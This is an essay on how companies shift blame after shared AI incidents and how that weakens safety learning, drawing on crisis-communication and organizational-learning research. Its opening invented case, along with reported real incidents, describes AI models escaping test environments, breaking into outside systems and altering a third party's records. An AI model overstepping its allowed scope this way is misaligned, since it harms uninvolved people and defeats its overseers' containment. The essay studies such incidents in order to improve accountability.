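# How blame-shifting after AI incidents distorts the safety lessons learned

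## What is a shared AI incident, and when does explaining it become blame-shifting?

A shared AI incident is a harmful event that involves an AI system and was caused in part by failures at two or more organizations. Usually one company trains the model, others test it, and others sell the software around it, while the harm may fall on a business with no connection to any of them. Each company tends to explain the event publicly while engineers are still working out what happened. Blame-shifting is a public account that moves responsibility from the speaker to another organization, a person or the AI model. It matters for safety if it changes which failures the companies fix.

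In an invented case, a developer hires a testing contractor to measure how well its newest model can find weaknesses in a company's computers. The contractor runs the test in an evaluation environment, a set of networked computers used for testing models, usually with no connection to the internet. A software supplier sells the contractor the program that keeps the network closed. During the test, the model reaches the internet, mistakes a real pharmacy wholesaler for the fictional company in its instructions, and alters the wholesaler's order records. About 300 deliveries of medicine arrive two days late.

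The supplier had shipped an update that switched off the network block, and its notes to customers did not mention the change. The contractor had last checked the block six weeks earlier, before the update. The developer had twice seen the same model stray outside its assigned task in smaller tests, but told nobody at the contractor and assigned nobody to monitor it that night. Each of these is a contributing failure, meaning a condition or decision without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful.

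By the next afternoon, all three companies have issued statements. The supplier says its product performed as documented and customers must verify their own networks. The contractor says a defect in another firm's software caused the breach, and that the supplier has patched it. The developer says the model did something nobody had told it to do or could have foreseen, in an environment that a contractor operated.

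The event would count as an AI incident under the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to. The blog beSpacific quotes this wording from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The definition does not help much with the three statements, which seem to disagree but largely answer different questions.

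### Cause, responsibility, liability and blame

The contractor's statement is about cause. Aviation has the most careful vocabulary for this, in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the accident investigation rules of the United Nations agency for civil aviation. A contributing factor, in those rules, is any action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. Identifying one implies nothing about fault or liability. (A contributing failure is narrower, since a thunderstorm can be a factor but only an organization can have failed.)

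All three companies meet this standard. If the block had been switched on, the model would have stayed inside. A fresh check would have shown the contractor that the network was open, and it would have postponed the test. If someone had been watching, the model might have been outside for only minutes. The contributions do not add up to 100%, so proving that the supplier's was large does not reduce the contractor's. Each company can therefore truthfully say that the incident would not have happened without another company's mistake.

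Trouble starts when one factor is called "the cause". The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, complains in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that journalists often read only the chapter on causes in a report of several hundred pages, and that the public then blames whoever appears in it. IFALPA wants investigators to write "contributing factors" instead, and lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators have dropped the word or never used it. Pilots have an interest here, since they are often the people in that chapter, but the point about readers still holds.

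The supplier's statement is about responsibility, which can mean either whose job it was to keep the network closed or who must act now. These can be different parties. If only the developer can build a control that halts its model in every contractor's test, then it is responsible for building one, even if nobody thinks it behaved badly on the night. One party's responsibility also doesn't shrink when another accepts some. The contractor still has to check, even if the supplier promises clearer notes.

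Legal liability is narrower, since it concerns who must pay or face a penalty under a particular body of law. Much of that law is unsettled for AI systems that act without instructions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faces a lawsuit over attacks by its AI agents, and that its rival Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, expects the argument to depend on what companies knew and what guardrails they had. In an interview with Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, he draws a comparison with a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. If he is right, "nobody could have foreseen it" is the most useful phrase in the developer's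 statement, and the developer has more reason to leave out the two earlier tests than anything else.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute's text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. A company in a California civil case can therefore still blame its contractor. The rule covers defences in court, so it does not stop a company from blaming the AI in a press release.

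People can also hold a company responsible without going to court. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, wanted some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said the platform would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

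*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as a judgement of an agent, either a person or a group, that the blamer must be able to justify. In its model, people first notice that an event broke a norm, then ask whether an agent caused it and whether the agent meant to. If the agent did mean to, blame depends on the agent's reasons. Otherwise, it depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have. Nobody in the invented case wanted medicine to arrive late, so blame depends on those last two questions. The contractor should have prevented the delay because keeping the network closed was its job, and it could have because it had six weeks in which to look.

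"The model acted on its own" is an appealing explanation for a developer because it focuses the inquiry on the model, so nobody gets as far as asking what the developer should have done. The claim may be partly true, since the model's behaviour could have been an alignment failure, meaning a failure in how the model itself reasons or behaves rather than in how its surroundings were set up. But the developer is responsible for the repair in either case, because a model cannot retrain itself or schedule an engineer for the night shift.

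The four ideas are harder to keep apart than to define. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, Spellman argues that judgements of blame and cause may influence each other. A company that wins the public argument about blame might therefore change what people believe about the cause without producing any new evidence. Headlines make this easier. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, frames the question as one of liability, under a headline saying that the law has no idea "who to blame".

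### When naming someone else distorts the lesson

The contractor was right about the supplier's software, and other customers who had installed the same update needed to know. Pointing out another company's failure can be accurate and useful, and a rule of etiquette against it would suppress safety information.

Suppose the contractor had written, "The supplier's update switched off our network block. We had not checked the block for six weeks, and we now check it before every test." That version is just as critical of the supplier, and it gives the reader two things to fix instead of one.

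The original version distorts learning because it hides a real contributing failure. It may also end the search for causes early, since "has now patched it" implies that the problem is solved. *Stop Rules*, a blog post from the diving-safety training company The Human Diver, reports that when investigators were asked where they stopped, they most often said they had reached a level where they could formulate a remedy. A blog post is weak evidence, but if the habit is common, a statement that already includes a remedy makes it easy for investigators to stop there.

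Blame-shifting is closely related to denial, minimization and defensive framing. Denial means saying that the event did not happen, or that the speaker did not cause it. Minimization means presenting the harm, or the speaker's part in it, as smaller than others describe it. Defensive framing is the broader term for any account of an incident shaped to protect the speaker's reputation or legal position. Outsiders can seldom see the motive behind an account, but they can judge it by what the speaker admits about its own failures, what the account leaves out, and whether later evidence overturned it.

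Here is the test applied to the invented statements, once the full record is available.

| Statement | Own failures admitted | Left out | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier: the product performed as documented | None | The update that switched off the block | Overturns it: the notes never mentioned the change |
| Contractor: a defect in another firm's software, now patched | None | Six weeks without a check | Supports it |
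| Developer: nobody could have foreseen this | None | Two earlier warnings; nobody on watch | Overturns it: the developer's own test records show the warnings |

The contractor's statement is the difficult case because it is factually accurate. But if everyone acts on it, the supplier fixes its update, the contractor still does no checks, and the next faulty product opens the network again.

The timing of a statement matters when applying the test. A company may not know about its own failures the day after an incident, so leaving them out then is weak evidence of blame-shifting. Leaving them out three months later, after its engineers have read the logs, is much stronger evidence. Admissions also deserve some suspicion, because a company can admit a small fault and keep quiet about a large one. The test has to apply to everyone, including the wholesaler, whose own security may have been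 flawed.

### From the statement to the repair

A public statement can affect safety only through what people do next. It can influence the scope of the investigation, which in turn affects the causes found, the corrective actions (changes meant to stop the incident from happening again), and the check that those actions worked.

Most of this sequence follows *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013), which divides learning inside an organization into investigating, planning interventions, carrying them out and evaluating them. In a survey of 303 Dutch safety professionals, the shares rating these stages as well performed in practice were 65%, 60%, 51% and 38%, respectively. Because each stage needs the output of the one before, the paper multiplies the shares and concludes that organizations used less than 10% of their potential to learn (the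 product is about 7.6%). This estimate is rough because it treats the opinions of safety staff as success rates. The survey also did not ask about public statements, so it is useful as a baseline showing that a great deal of learning is lost, before anyone has shown that blame-shifting contributes to the loss.

Framing could affect the lessons learned at several stages, starting with the scope of the investigation. If the contractor has publicly described the incident as a software defect, it may ask its engineers to investigate the software, and then nobody requests the developer's old test records. Public databases can also narrow the scope. The OECD AI Incidents Monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an AI-generated entry on intrusions during tests in 2026, attributes them to Anthropic's models and "misconfigured test environments" and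 names no testing contractor. Anyone who starts from this entry will therefore have only one company to examine at first.

The scope of an investigation limits which causes investigators can find. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", a phrase Reiman and Rollenhagen cite when discussing how prior assumptions shape the findings of accident investigations.

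Finding a cause does not guarantee that it gets fixed. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2010) describes cognitive and political biases, among other factors, that lead to recommendations that don't address the causes an investigation has identified. The way a company frames an incident could have the same effect. A developer that has called an event unforeseeable would find it embarrassing to announce a new system for acting on warnings, and a company that has declared the problem solved has little to gain from testing whether it is. Companies neglect such testing anyway. In the three firms they studied closely, Drupsteen and colleagues found no example of anyone evaluating whether the actions taken would prevent future incidents.

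The Dutch model is harder to apply to shared incidents because it describes learning within a single organization. In the invented case, three companies each run their own investigation. The developer's failure to pass on its warnings involved two of the companies, but each company could complete its own investigation competently without treating that failure as its problem.

If a study of a hundred shared incidents found that companies with defensive statements made fewer repairs, it would not show that the statements caused the missing repairs. The threat of a large lawsuit might make a company both guarded in public and reluctant to record its faults in private. A badly run company might be bad at candour and maintenance for the same reasons. Companies might also talk about their contractors because they have no repairs of their own to announce. And a secretive company may fix things without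 telling anyone, so outsiders would wrongly count its repairs as missing.

Investigations can also be narrow when the investigators have no company to protect. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, compared three inquiries into the death of a heart patient at a Swedish university hospital in 2010. The hospital's own team took 4 months and wrote 14 pages, the health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18, and the national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81. All three located the causes in departures from normal practice close to the death in time and place, and none gave much weight to the wider system. This is a single case, but the two outside bodies explained the death about as narrowly as the hospital did.

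Showing that framing caused the damage would require evidence from inside the chain. The best evidence would be dated records, such as a Monday investigation plan that covers the contractor's checks, a Tuesday press release about the supplier, and a Wednesday revision of the plan that omits the checks.

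## What do accused companies say, and what do they gain by it?

Companies blamed each other for accidents long before AI, and public relations researchers have studied their statements for decades. Much of this research draws on two theories. Image repair theory, by the communication scholar William Benoit, lists what an accused person or company can say. Situational crisis communication theory (SCCT), by Timothy Coombs, is meant to predict which response will best protect a company's reputation, depending on how responsible the public holds it for the event.

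### Benoit's image repair theory

Benoit (1997) argues in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* that an accusation threatens a company's image only if people who matter to the company believe that it is responsible for an act and that the act was offensive. These beliefs matter more than whether they are true, so an innocent company that everybody suspects still has an image to repair.

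Benoit sorts the ways a company can respond to an accusation into five categories. The company can dispute its part in the act through denial or evasion of responsibility. It can address how bad the act looks by reducing its offensiveness or taking corrective action. It can also confess, apologize and ask for forgiveness, which Benoit calls mortification. Many of Benoit's examples come from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska and from accusations that the retailer Sears charged customers for car repairs they did not need.

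| Category | Variant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Simple denial | Coca-Cola rejected Pepsi's charge that it made other customers subsidize McDonald's |
| Denial | Shifting the blame | Exxon's chairman blamed state officials and the Coast Guard for the slow start of the clean-up |
| Evasion of responsibility | Provocation | A company says it moved a factory because a new state law cut its profits (hypothetical) |
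| Evasion of responsibility | Defeasibility (lack of information or control) | An executive misses a meeting because nobody mentioned the new date (hypothetical) |
| Evasion of responsibility | Accident | Sears called its repair mistakes inadvertent |
| Evasion of responsibility | Good intentions | Sears said it would never knowingly betray its customers' trust |
| Reducing offensiveness | Bolstering | Exxon praised its own clean-up as swift and competent |
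| Reducing offensiveness | Minimization | Exxon counted 300 dead birds when Alaska had collected tens of thousands |
| Reducing offensiveness | Differentiation | Sears described the unneeded repairs as preventative maintenance |
| Reducing offensiveness | Transcendence | A company says the benefits of its animal experiments outweigh the harm (hypothetical) |
| Reducing offensiveness | Attacking the accuser | Pepsi told restaurants that Coca-Cola was making them subsidize their largest competitor |
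| Reducing offensiveness | Compensation | A cinema that had turned away disabled customers offered them free passes |
| Corrective action | (no variants) | AT&T promised to spend billions on reliability after a telephone outage in New York |
| Mortification | (no variants) | AT&T's chairman apologized to everyone the outage had affected |

The three companies in the invented pharmacy case all used strategies from the upper half of this table. The supplier used simple denial, saying its product had performed as documented. The contractor shifted the blame to the supplier. The developer claimed defeasibility, saying nobody could have foreseen what the model did. It also shifted a little blame by mentioning who operated the test environment.

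Blaming the model itself is harder to classify. It shifts the blame if the model is seen as an agent, but if the model is seen as equipment, the developer is saying that it could not control its own equipment, which is unlikely to reassure people. Benoit commented that Exxon, which tried to blame the ship's captain, had to share whatever blame he deserved because it had hired him and put him in command. The same reasoning applies to a developer on either view, because it trains its model and decides who may run it.

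Benoit advises a company that is at fault to admit it immediately, because it will lose credibility if it falsely denies fault and the truth comes out. He concedes that an admission may invite lawsuits. But he thinks shifting blame can succeed when someone else really is at fault. After somebody poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its maker blamed an unknown criminal, and the public accepted this. The company also introduced tamper-resistant packaging, and after a second poisoning it gave up capsules. A company can therefore reject blame and still make its product safer.

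In Benoit's scheme, a company's promise to fix a problem counts as corrective action. AT&T's promise counted as soon as the chairman made it, before any engineer had done anything. Benoit warns that the strategy can backfire if the company doesn't keep its promise, but that can happen only if somebody checks whether it did.

### Coombs's situational crisis communication theory

SCCT builds on attribution theory, developed by the psychologist Bernard Weiner. People look for causes, especially when something bad happens unexpectedly. They get angry and want to punish a person who they think could have controlled the cause, but they feel sympathy and are more willing to help if they think nobody could have. Coombs applies the same reasoning to companies. The more responsibility people assign to a company, the worse they think of it, the angrier they feel, and the less inclined they are to buy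 from it.

Coombs groups crises into three clusters by how much responsibility people usually assign to the company. The victim cluster includes natural disasters, product tampering and false rumours, for which the company gets very little blame. The accidental cluster covers technical failures, such as a broken machine or a product with a technical defect, and the company gets some blame. The preventable cluster, which Coombs also calls intentional, covers human error and misconduct, and the company gets most of the blame.

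He also groups the possible responses by how much responsibility the company accepts:

- **Deny:** the company says there is no crisis, attacks its accuser or names a scapegoat.
- **Diminish:** the company says it had little control over the event, or that the damage is smaller than people think.
- **Rebuild:** the company apologizes or pays compensation.
- **Bolster:** the company recalls its past good works, thanks those who helped or presents itself as a victim too. Coombs recommends this only as a supplement to the other responses.

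Coombs advises a company to first tell people how to protect themselves, express concern for the victims and explain what it is doing to prevent a repeat. After that, the response should match the blame. Denial suits false rumours, diminishing suits accidents, and rebuilding suits preventable crises. Coombs does not recommend apologizing as much as possible. In his experiments, a full apology for an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an excuse accompanied by information and sympathy, and it cost more. An excessive response can also make people suspect the crisis is worse than they had thought.

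A history of similar crises increases the blame a company receives, so the public may treat an accident as harshly as a preventable crisis. Coombs (2013) calls this the "Velcro effect" and adds that a good record offers limited protection.

In a shared AI incident, a company benefits if people place its part in the accidental cluster rather than the preventable one. "The network block malfunctioned" describes a technical failure, and "We had not checked the block for six weeks" describes human error. Both are true of the same night, but SCCT predicts that the second will do more damage to the contractor's reputation. The developer has a similar reason to keep quiet about its two earlier warnings, because they would look like a history of problems. Both companies can respond to these incentives without lying, by choosing which true statements to publish.

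### How well does the advice work?

The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Ma and Zhan (2016), *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, which combines 35 investigations from 24 studies. The more responsible people held an organization, the worse they thought of it, with a correlation of −0.54, which is strong for this kind of research. Using the response recommended by situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) was linked to a better reputation, but the correlation was only 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that responsibility accounts for about 29% of the variation in reputation and using the recommended response for about 5%.

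Blame-shifting is meant to change perceived responsibility, so the first figure shows why companies keep trying it, even though a press officer might conclude from the second that the wording hardly matters. The two averages don't show how far a company's statements can change that perception, particularly when two other companies are making statements too.

The 0.23 is also an average of quite different results, which varied with the type of crisis, the participants, how researchers measured reputation and the story they invented. Coombs's reply, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, accepts that the theory has boundaries and that other approaches sometimes give better guidance.

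Direct tests of Benoit's categories disagree about which works best. *Prescribing versus describing*, which claims to be the first experiment to compare all five in a single crisis, tested responses to a harmful product. Reducing offensiveness protected the company's reputation better than the other four, including apology and corrective action. *No Excuses* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It randomly assigned 534 people to 14 groups, one for each strategy, and they responded best to apology and corrective action. A 2017 review by Arendt and colleagues also favoured corrective action and found that denial often failed. But much of the literature it covers consists of case studies, in which the researcher usually decides whether a company's response succeeded, so the review is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

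Researchers agree more about timing. "Stealing thunder" means disclosing your own bad news first, as trial lawyers do with the weak points of their case. In an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), readers found a company more credible when it announced its own crisis than when another source did. An evidence review from the Institute for Public Relations lists the benefit of being first to report a crisis among the field's most consistent findings.

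These results give companies some reason to be candid. However, the experiments concern a company disclosing its own problem, whereas the first company to speak after a shared incident can disclose another company's. It also speaks before the engineers have finished investigating. A contractor that rushes to issue a statement about its supplier's software may therefore follow the advice about timing but get the causes wrong.

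### Blame and later performance

Some researchers have studied whether companies do better after accepting blame, which is closer to a real outcome than questionnaire answers are. In *Mea Culpa*, Lee, Peterson and Tiedens (2004) studied how companies explained poor results between 1975 and 1995. Shares in companies that named specific internal causes within their control performed 14% to 19% better in the following year than shares in companies that blamed uncontrollable causes such as the weather.

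That is a large difference, but the explanation may not have caused it. Tiedens has suggested that executives who really believe they could have controlled a mistake will probably also change what they do. Investors might then be rewarding the change rather than the admission. Companies may also be more willing to admit problems that are easy to fix.

A newer test found much less. In *Do top management performance attribution patterns matter to subsequent organizational outcomes?*, Lehmberg and Tangpong (2018) studied 50 American and 50 Japanese firms after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. They counted the sentences in each firm's letter to shareholders that blamed outside causes for bad results and those that blamed the firm itself. They then tracked the firms' profitability, controlling for size, debt, industry, earlier performance and several other differences.

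Firms that put more blame on outside causes improved slightly less over the next two years (standardized coefficient −0.133). Adding this blame to the statistical model explained a further 1.8% of the variation in improvement. Blaming outside causes did not predict profitability a year later. Firms that blamed themselves saw no measurable benefit in improvement or profitability, while those that took credit for good results tended to do better on both.

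Lehmberg and Tangpong argue that blaming the outside world lets a firm carry on as before. This may well be right, but the global economy really had collapsed, and the firms it hurt most had more reason to mention it and more trouble recovering. More usefully, they suggest that self-blame brought no benefit because managers who accept responsibility may still misidentify the cause or choose the wrong remedy.

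### Three companies and an oil spill

The best-known case of companies blaming each other for a disaster involves BP, Transocean and Halliburton. On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. BP was in charge of the well. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton had pumped the cement meant to seal the well.

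Executives from all three companies testified to the US Senate on May 11. BP's Lamar McKay pointed to Transocean's blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have closed the well. Steven Newman of Transocean said that offshore projects begin and end with the operator, which was BP, and questioned the cement and the steel casing. Tim Probert of Halliburton said his company had followed BP's plan. President Obama called their testimony a ridiculous spectacle.

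Much of what the executives said was accurate. The blowout preventer did fail to seal the well, the cement did fail, and BP had made the main decisions. Later inquiries also found failures that each company had less reason to mention. BP's supervisors and Transocean's crew had both misread a pressure test whose results indicated that the well was not sealed. Halliburton's own laboratory tests had cast doubt on the stability of its cement. In 2014, a federal judge, Carl Barbier, found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the legal fault, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%. By the test applied to the pharmacy case, all three companies resemble the contractor, who made a correct accusation but gave an incomplete account.

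BP used several of Benoit's strategies within two months. In early May its chief executive, Tony Hayward, said that the accident was not BP's but that BP was responsible for cleaning up the oil. He later described the amount of oil as tiny compared with the ocean. In June, he apologized in BP advertisements, and the company agreed to a $20 billion compensation fund. The SCCT guidelines reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Situational crisis communication theory* advise against this sort of mixture, on the grounds that combining denial with excuses or apologies makes the whole response less effective.

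It is impossible to tell whether BP gained or lost by its choice of words. Its share price more than halved between the explosion and late June, but oil was still pouring into the sea and the expected bill kept growing. An experiment can describe the same disaster to two groups of readers and change only the company's statement, but there is no matching spill in which BP said something else.

Halliburton's case gives a rarer view of what happened behind a public accusation. The company had recommended that BP fit the well with 21 centralizers, collars that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole, and it criticized BP for using six. After the explosion, Halliburton ran computer simulations comparing the two numbers and found little difference. In 2013, it pleaded guilty to destroying the results. This doesn't prove that Halliburton destroyed them because it wanted to blame BP, since it could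 also have done so for fear of lawsuits. But the results concerned a technical question that investigators needed to answer, and they were inconvenient for the company's public account.

### Is it easier to forgive an algorithm?

A company that uses AI can blame the AI for a mistake instead of its staff. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, tested whether this helps the company. In a series of experiments, people read about a company's mistake, made by either an algorithm or the company's staff, and then rated the company.

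People usually judged a company less harshly when an algorithm, rather than its employees, had caused the harm. In one experiment, 251 people read that a cruise control fault had forced Fiat Chrysler to recall 4.8 million vehicles. Those told that an algorithm had caused the fault liked the company somewhat better than those told that employees had. They also thought the algorithm less capable of intending and acting than the employees, and less responsible for the harm. Srinivasan and Abi consider this difference in perception the main reason for the milder judgment of the company, although their analysis showed that it accounts for only part of the effect.

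The effect extended to behaviour. In another experiment, a retailer's charity advertisement used the phrase "Chinese virus" for COVID-19. Participants could donate up to 150 cents of their pay through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

But the advantage depended heavily on the kind of algorithm and its task. Higher scores below mean more favorable attitudes toward the company.

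| Mistake | Type of algorithm or task | Algorithm to blame | People to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cruise control | Plain algorithm | 4.59 | 4.17 |
| Bad investments | Plain algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Bad investments | Algorithm named Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter | Plain algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter | Machine-learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
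| Unfair university admissions | Marking down test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| Unfair university admissions | Judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Unsuitable clothes | Chosen without the customer | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Unsuitable clothes | Chosen together with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

The advantage disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, was described as learning from data, or interacted with customers. When an algorithm judged applicants' personalities, people were harsher on the university than if staff had done it. Today's AI models learn from data, hold conversations and make subjective judgements, and Anthropic's has a human name, Claude. If these results still apply, blaming the AI should work worst for the companies with the most opportunity to do so. This extrapolates from experiments about investment software and clothes shopping, and people have had several years of using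 AI since then.

Newer work mostly agrees. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that people tend to blame the AI first, but blame the company more if it overstated what its AI could do, and judge the AI more harshly if it seems human. A developer that has advertised how capable its model is will therefore have trouble presenting itself as a bystander. Falsely denying that AI was involved is also risky. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) reports an experiment with 401 people in which companies that falsely played down their use of AI drew harsher moral judgements than honest ones. This risk deters a company only if it expects the truth to come out.

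Companies can also blame the people who use the AI. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 586 Americans a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developers or the customers. The airline then replied that customers were at fault, with or without expressing empathy for them. When the reply expressed empathy, participants rated the airline's reputation at about 4.3 out of 7 on average, whoever the story had blamed. When it didn't, the average was 3.96 if the story had also blamed customers and 3.46 if it had blamed someone else.

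Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that blaming customers empathetically can significantly reduce the damage to a company's reputation. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that blaming customers kindly works better than blaming them coldly. Every version of the airline shifted the blame, so the experiment doesn't show how an apology or a plain account of the fault would have scored. A company could easily read the study as permission to blame its customers as long as it sounds sympathetic.

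### What the ratings leave out

Srinivasan and Abi ran another experiment in which Fiat Chrysler responded to the cruise control fault by promising either more human supervision or more technological supervision. When an algorithm had caused the fault, the company scored 4.13 if it promised human supervision and 4.71 if it promised technological supervision. The researchers therefore advise companies not to publicize human supervision after an algorithm's error, though they acknowledge that it "may actually be effective in fixing the algorithm".

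The developer in the pharmacy case had nobody monitoring its model. If it followed this advice, it would avoid mentioning the fix it needs. It could still quietly hire someone for the night shift, but then its customers and the contractor would have no promise to hold it to.

Srinivasan and Abi also acknowledge that they did not ask people to distinguish between the algorithm, its designer and the company that used it, the distinction companies argue about after a shared incident. They studied single errors with fairly limited harm. They expect that people would react very badly to a disaster with dozens of deaths whether a person or an algorithm caused it.

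The most serious limitation of nearly all this research is that it doesn't measure whether companies make the repairs they promise. Kim, Avery and Lariscy (2011) analysed 51 articles on crisis responses from 1991 to 2009 and found that researchers concentrated on reputation. Later experiments mostly measure reputation too, along with anger, sympathy and willingness to buy. Participants typically fill in a questionnaire right after reading a statement, so a company that never makes a promised repair gets the same score as one that does.

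## Does shifting blame make organizations learn less?

Studies of learning show more directly than reputation ratings whether organizations fix what went wrong, because they measure whether people and organizations do better after a failure. The best-known ones study heart surgeons, airlines, car makers and people solving problems, so applying them to an AI developer takes some extrapolation. They also don't follow a company from a blame-shifting statement to its next accident.

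### Owning up to a failure

An attribution is a person's explanation of an event. An internal attribution puts the cause in oneself ("I misread the figures"), and an external one puts it elsewhere ("the figures were wrong"). In *'My Bad!'*, Myers, Staats and Gino (2014) predicted that people learn more from a failure if they attribute it internally, and that they are less likely to make an internal attribution when it is unclear who was responsible. According to the blog Mistake Bank, field and laboratory tests supported both predictions.

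In a 2015 *Harvard Business Review* article, reproduced in LTD Management's *Organizations Don't Learn* (2016), Gino and Staats describe a study they ran with Myers. Participants worked on two decision problems a week apart, each with a correct solution that few of them found. Those who took responsibility for doing badly on the first problem were almost three times as likely to solve the second.

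That is a big difference, but the people who took responsibility may have differed from the others in other ways too. Someone who looks honestly at a bad decision may also be more careful with the next problem. And because few people solved either problem, most of those who took responsibility could still have failed, even with triple the success rate.

The prediction about unclear responsibility is especially relevant to shared incidents. In the pharmacy case, the developer's engineers could read the contractor's statement about faulty software and sincerely conclude that the missing night shift hadn't mattered much. When three companies blame each other, each company's staff can easily find an outside explanation for what went wrong.

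Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other studies, which Gino denies. Several co-authors responded to the concerns about Gino's work by setting up Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in their joint papers came from. The site covers published papers, so it does not list *'My Bad!'*, a working paper. It does list the study of surgeons described next, and records that Gino did not collect its data.

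### Surgeons learn from their colleagues' failures

A heart surgeon whose patient dies has good reason to ask what went wrong, but can also blame other things, since many heart patients are very ill. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009 as they took up a new kind of bypass operation, performed while the heart is beating. The data covered 6,516 operations, and about 3% of the patients died in hospital.

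For each operation, the researchers counted the surgeon's earlier successes and patient deaths, and those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They then estimated how each count predicted the next patient's chance of dying. They controlled for the patient's age and illnesses, for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and for changes over time. The middle column below shows their coefficients as changes in the odds of death.

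| Earlier experience | Odds that the next patient dies, per earlier case | Results for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own deaths | About 19% higher | 76% worse |
| Surgeon's own successes | About 0.7% lower | 46% better |
| Colleagues' deaths | About 3.5% lower | 37.5% better |
| Colleagues' successes | No clear change | No clear change |

Surgeons did worse after their own patients died and better after their colleagues' patients died, although the evidence about colleagues is statistically weaker. KC and colleagues argue that surgeons attribute their own patients' deaths to bad luck or a hard case and don't look much further, but when a colleague's patient dies, they attribute the death to something the colleague did and try to avoid doing the same.

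This explanation fits the data, but nobody asked the surgeons what they blamed. KC and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't identify the mechanism. Surgeons may instead lose confidence after a death. A surgeon whose skills were declining would also have more deaths early on and still more later, without blaming anyone. The controls for lasting differences between surgeons would not account for such a decline.

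People can also learn little from failure because they stop paying attention, even when they don't blame anyone else. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* describes experiments in which people guessed between two answers, so a wrong guess revealed the correct answer as clearly as a right one did. They still learned less after guessing wrong, and often couldn't remember what they had guessed. The paper attributes this to people disengaging.

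Past success seemed to help the surgeons. By the model's estimates, another patient death predicted worse results until a surgeon had performed about 276 successful operations. The average surgeon in the data performed about 92 operations in total. KC and colleagues suggest that surgeons with good records find a death less threatening, and so have less need to explain it away.

In the same study, deaths at other hospitals had no measurable effect on a surgeon's results. Surgeons may have learned from a colleague's case because they could hear the details, while they heard at most rumours about deaths elsewhere. If so, the rest of the industry won't learn much from a public accusation against one company unless it includes enough detail for engineers to use.

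### Is blame-shifting contagious?

Fast and Tiedens (2010) ran four experiments to investigate whether people who see someone shift blame become more likely to do it themselves. In the first, 100 people read about a political failure of Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California (Live Science, *Workplace Blame Is Contagious and Detrimental*). He had called an expensive special election in 2005 to pass four propositions, which voters rejected (Pacific Standard, *Blaming Others Is Contagious Behavior*). In one version of the story he blamed special interest groups, and in the other he took responsibility.

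The participants then wrote about a failure of their own. Those who had read the governor blaming others were more likely to blame somebody else, even though their failures had nothing to do with his. Fast and Tiedens think seeing someone blame others makes people feel they need to protect their own image, according to USC's *Shifting Blame is Socially Contagious*. The effect disappeared when participants first did an unrelated exercise that affirmed their sense of self.

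This could plausibly happen inside a company. Engineers investigating an incident have usually read their employer's press release, and if it blames a supplier, they may become more defensive about their own work. But Fast and Tiedens studied people reading about a politician, and they measured blame rather than learning. Their experiments don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it persists after colleagues meet to go through the logs.

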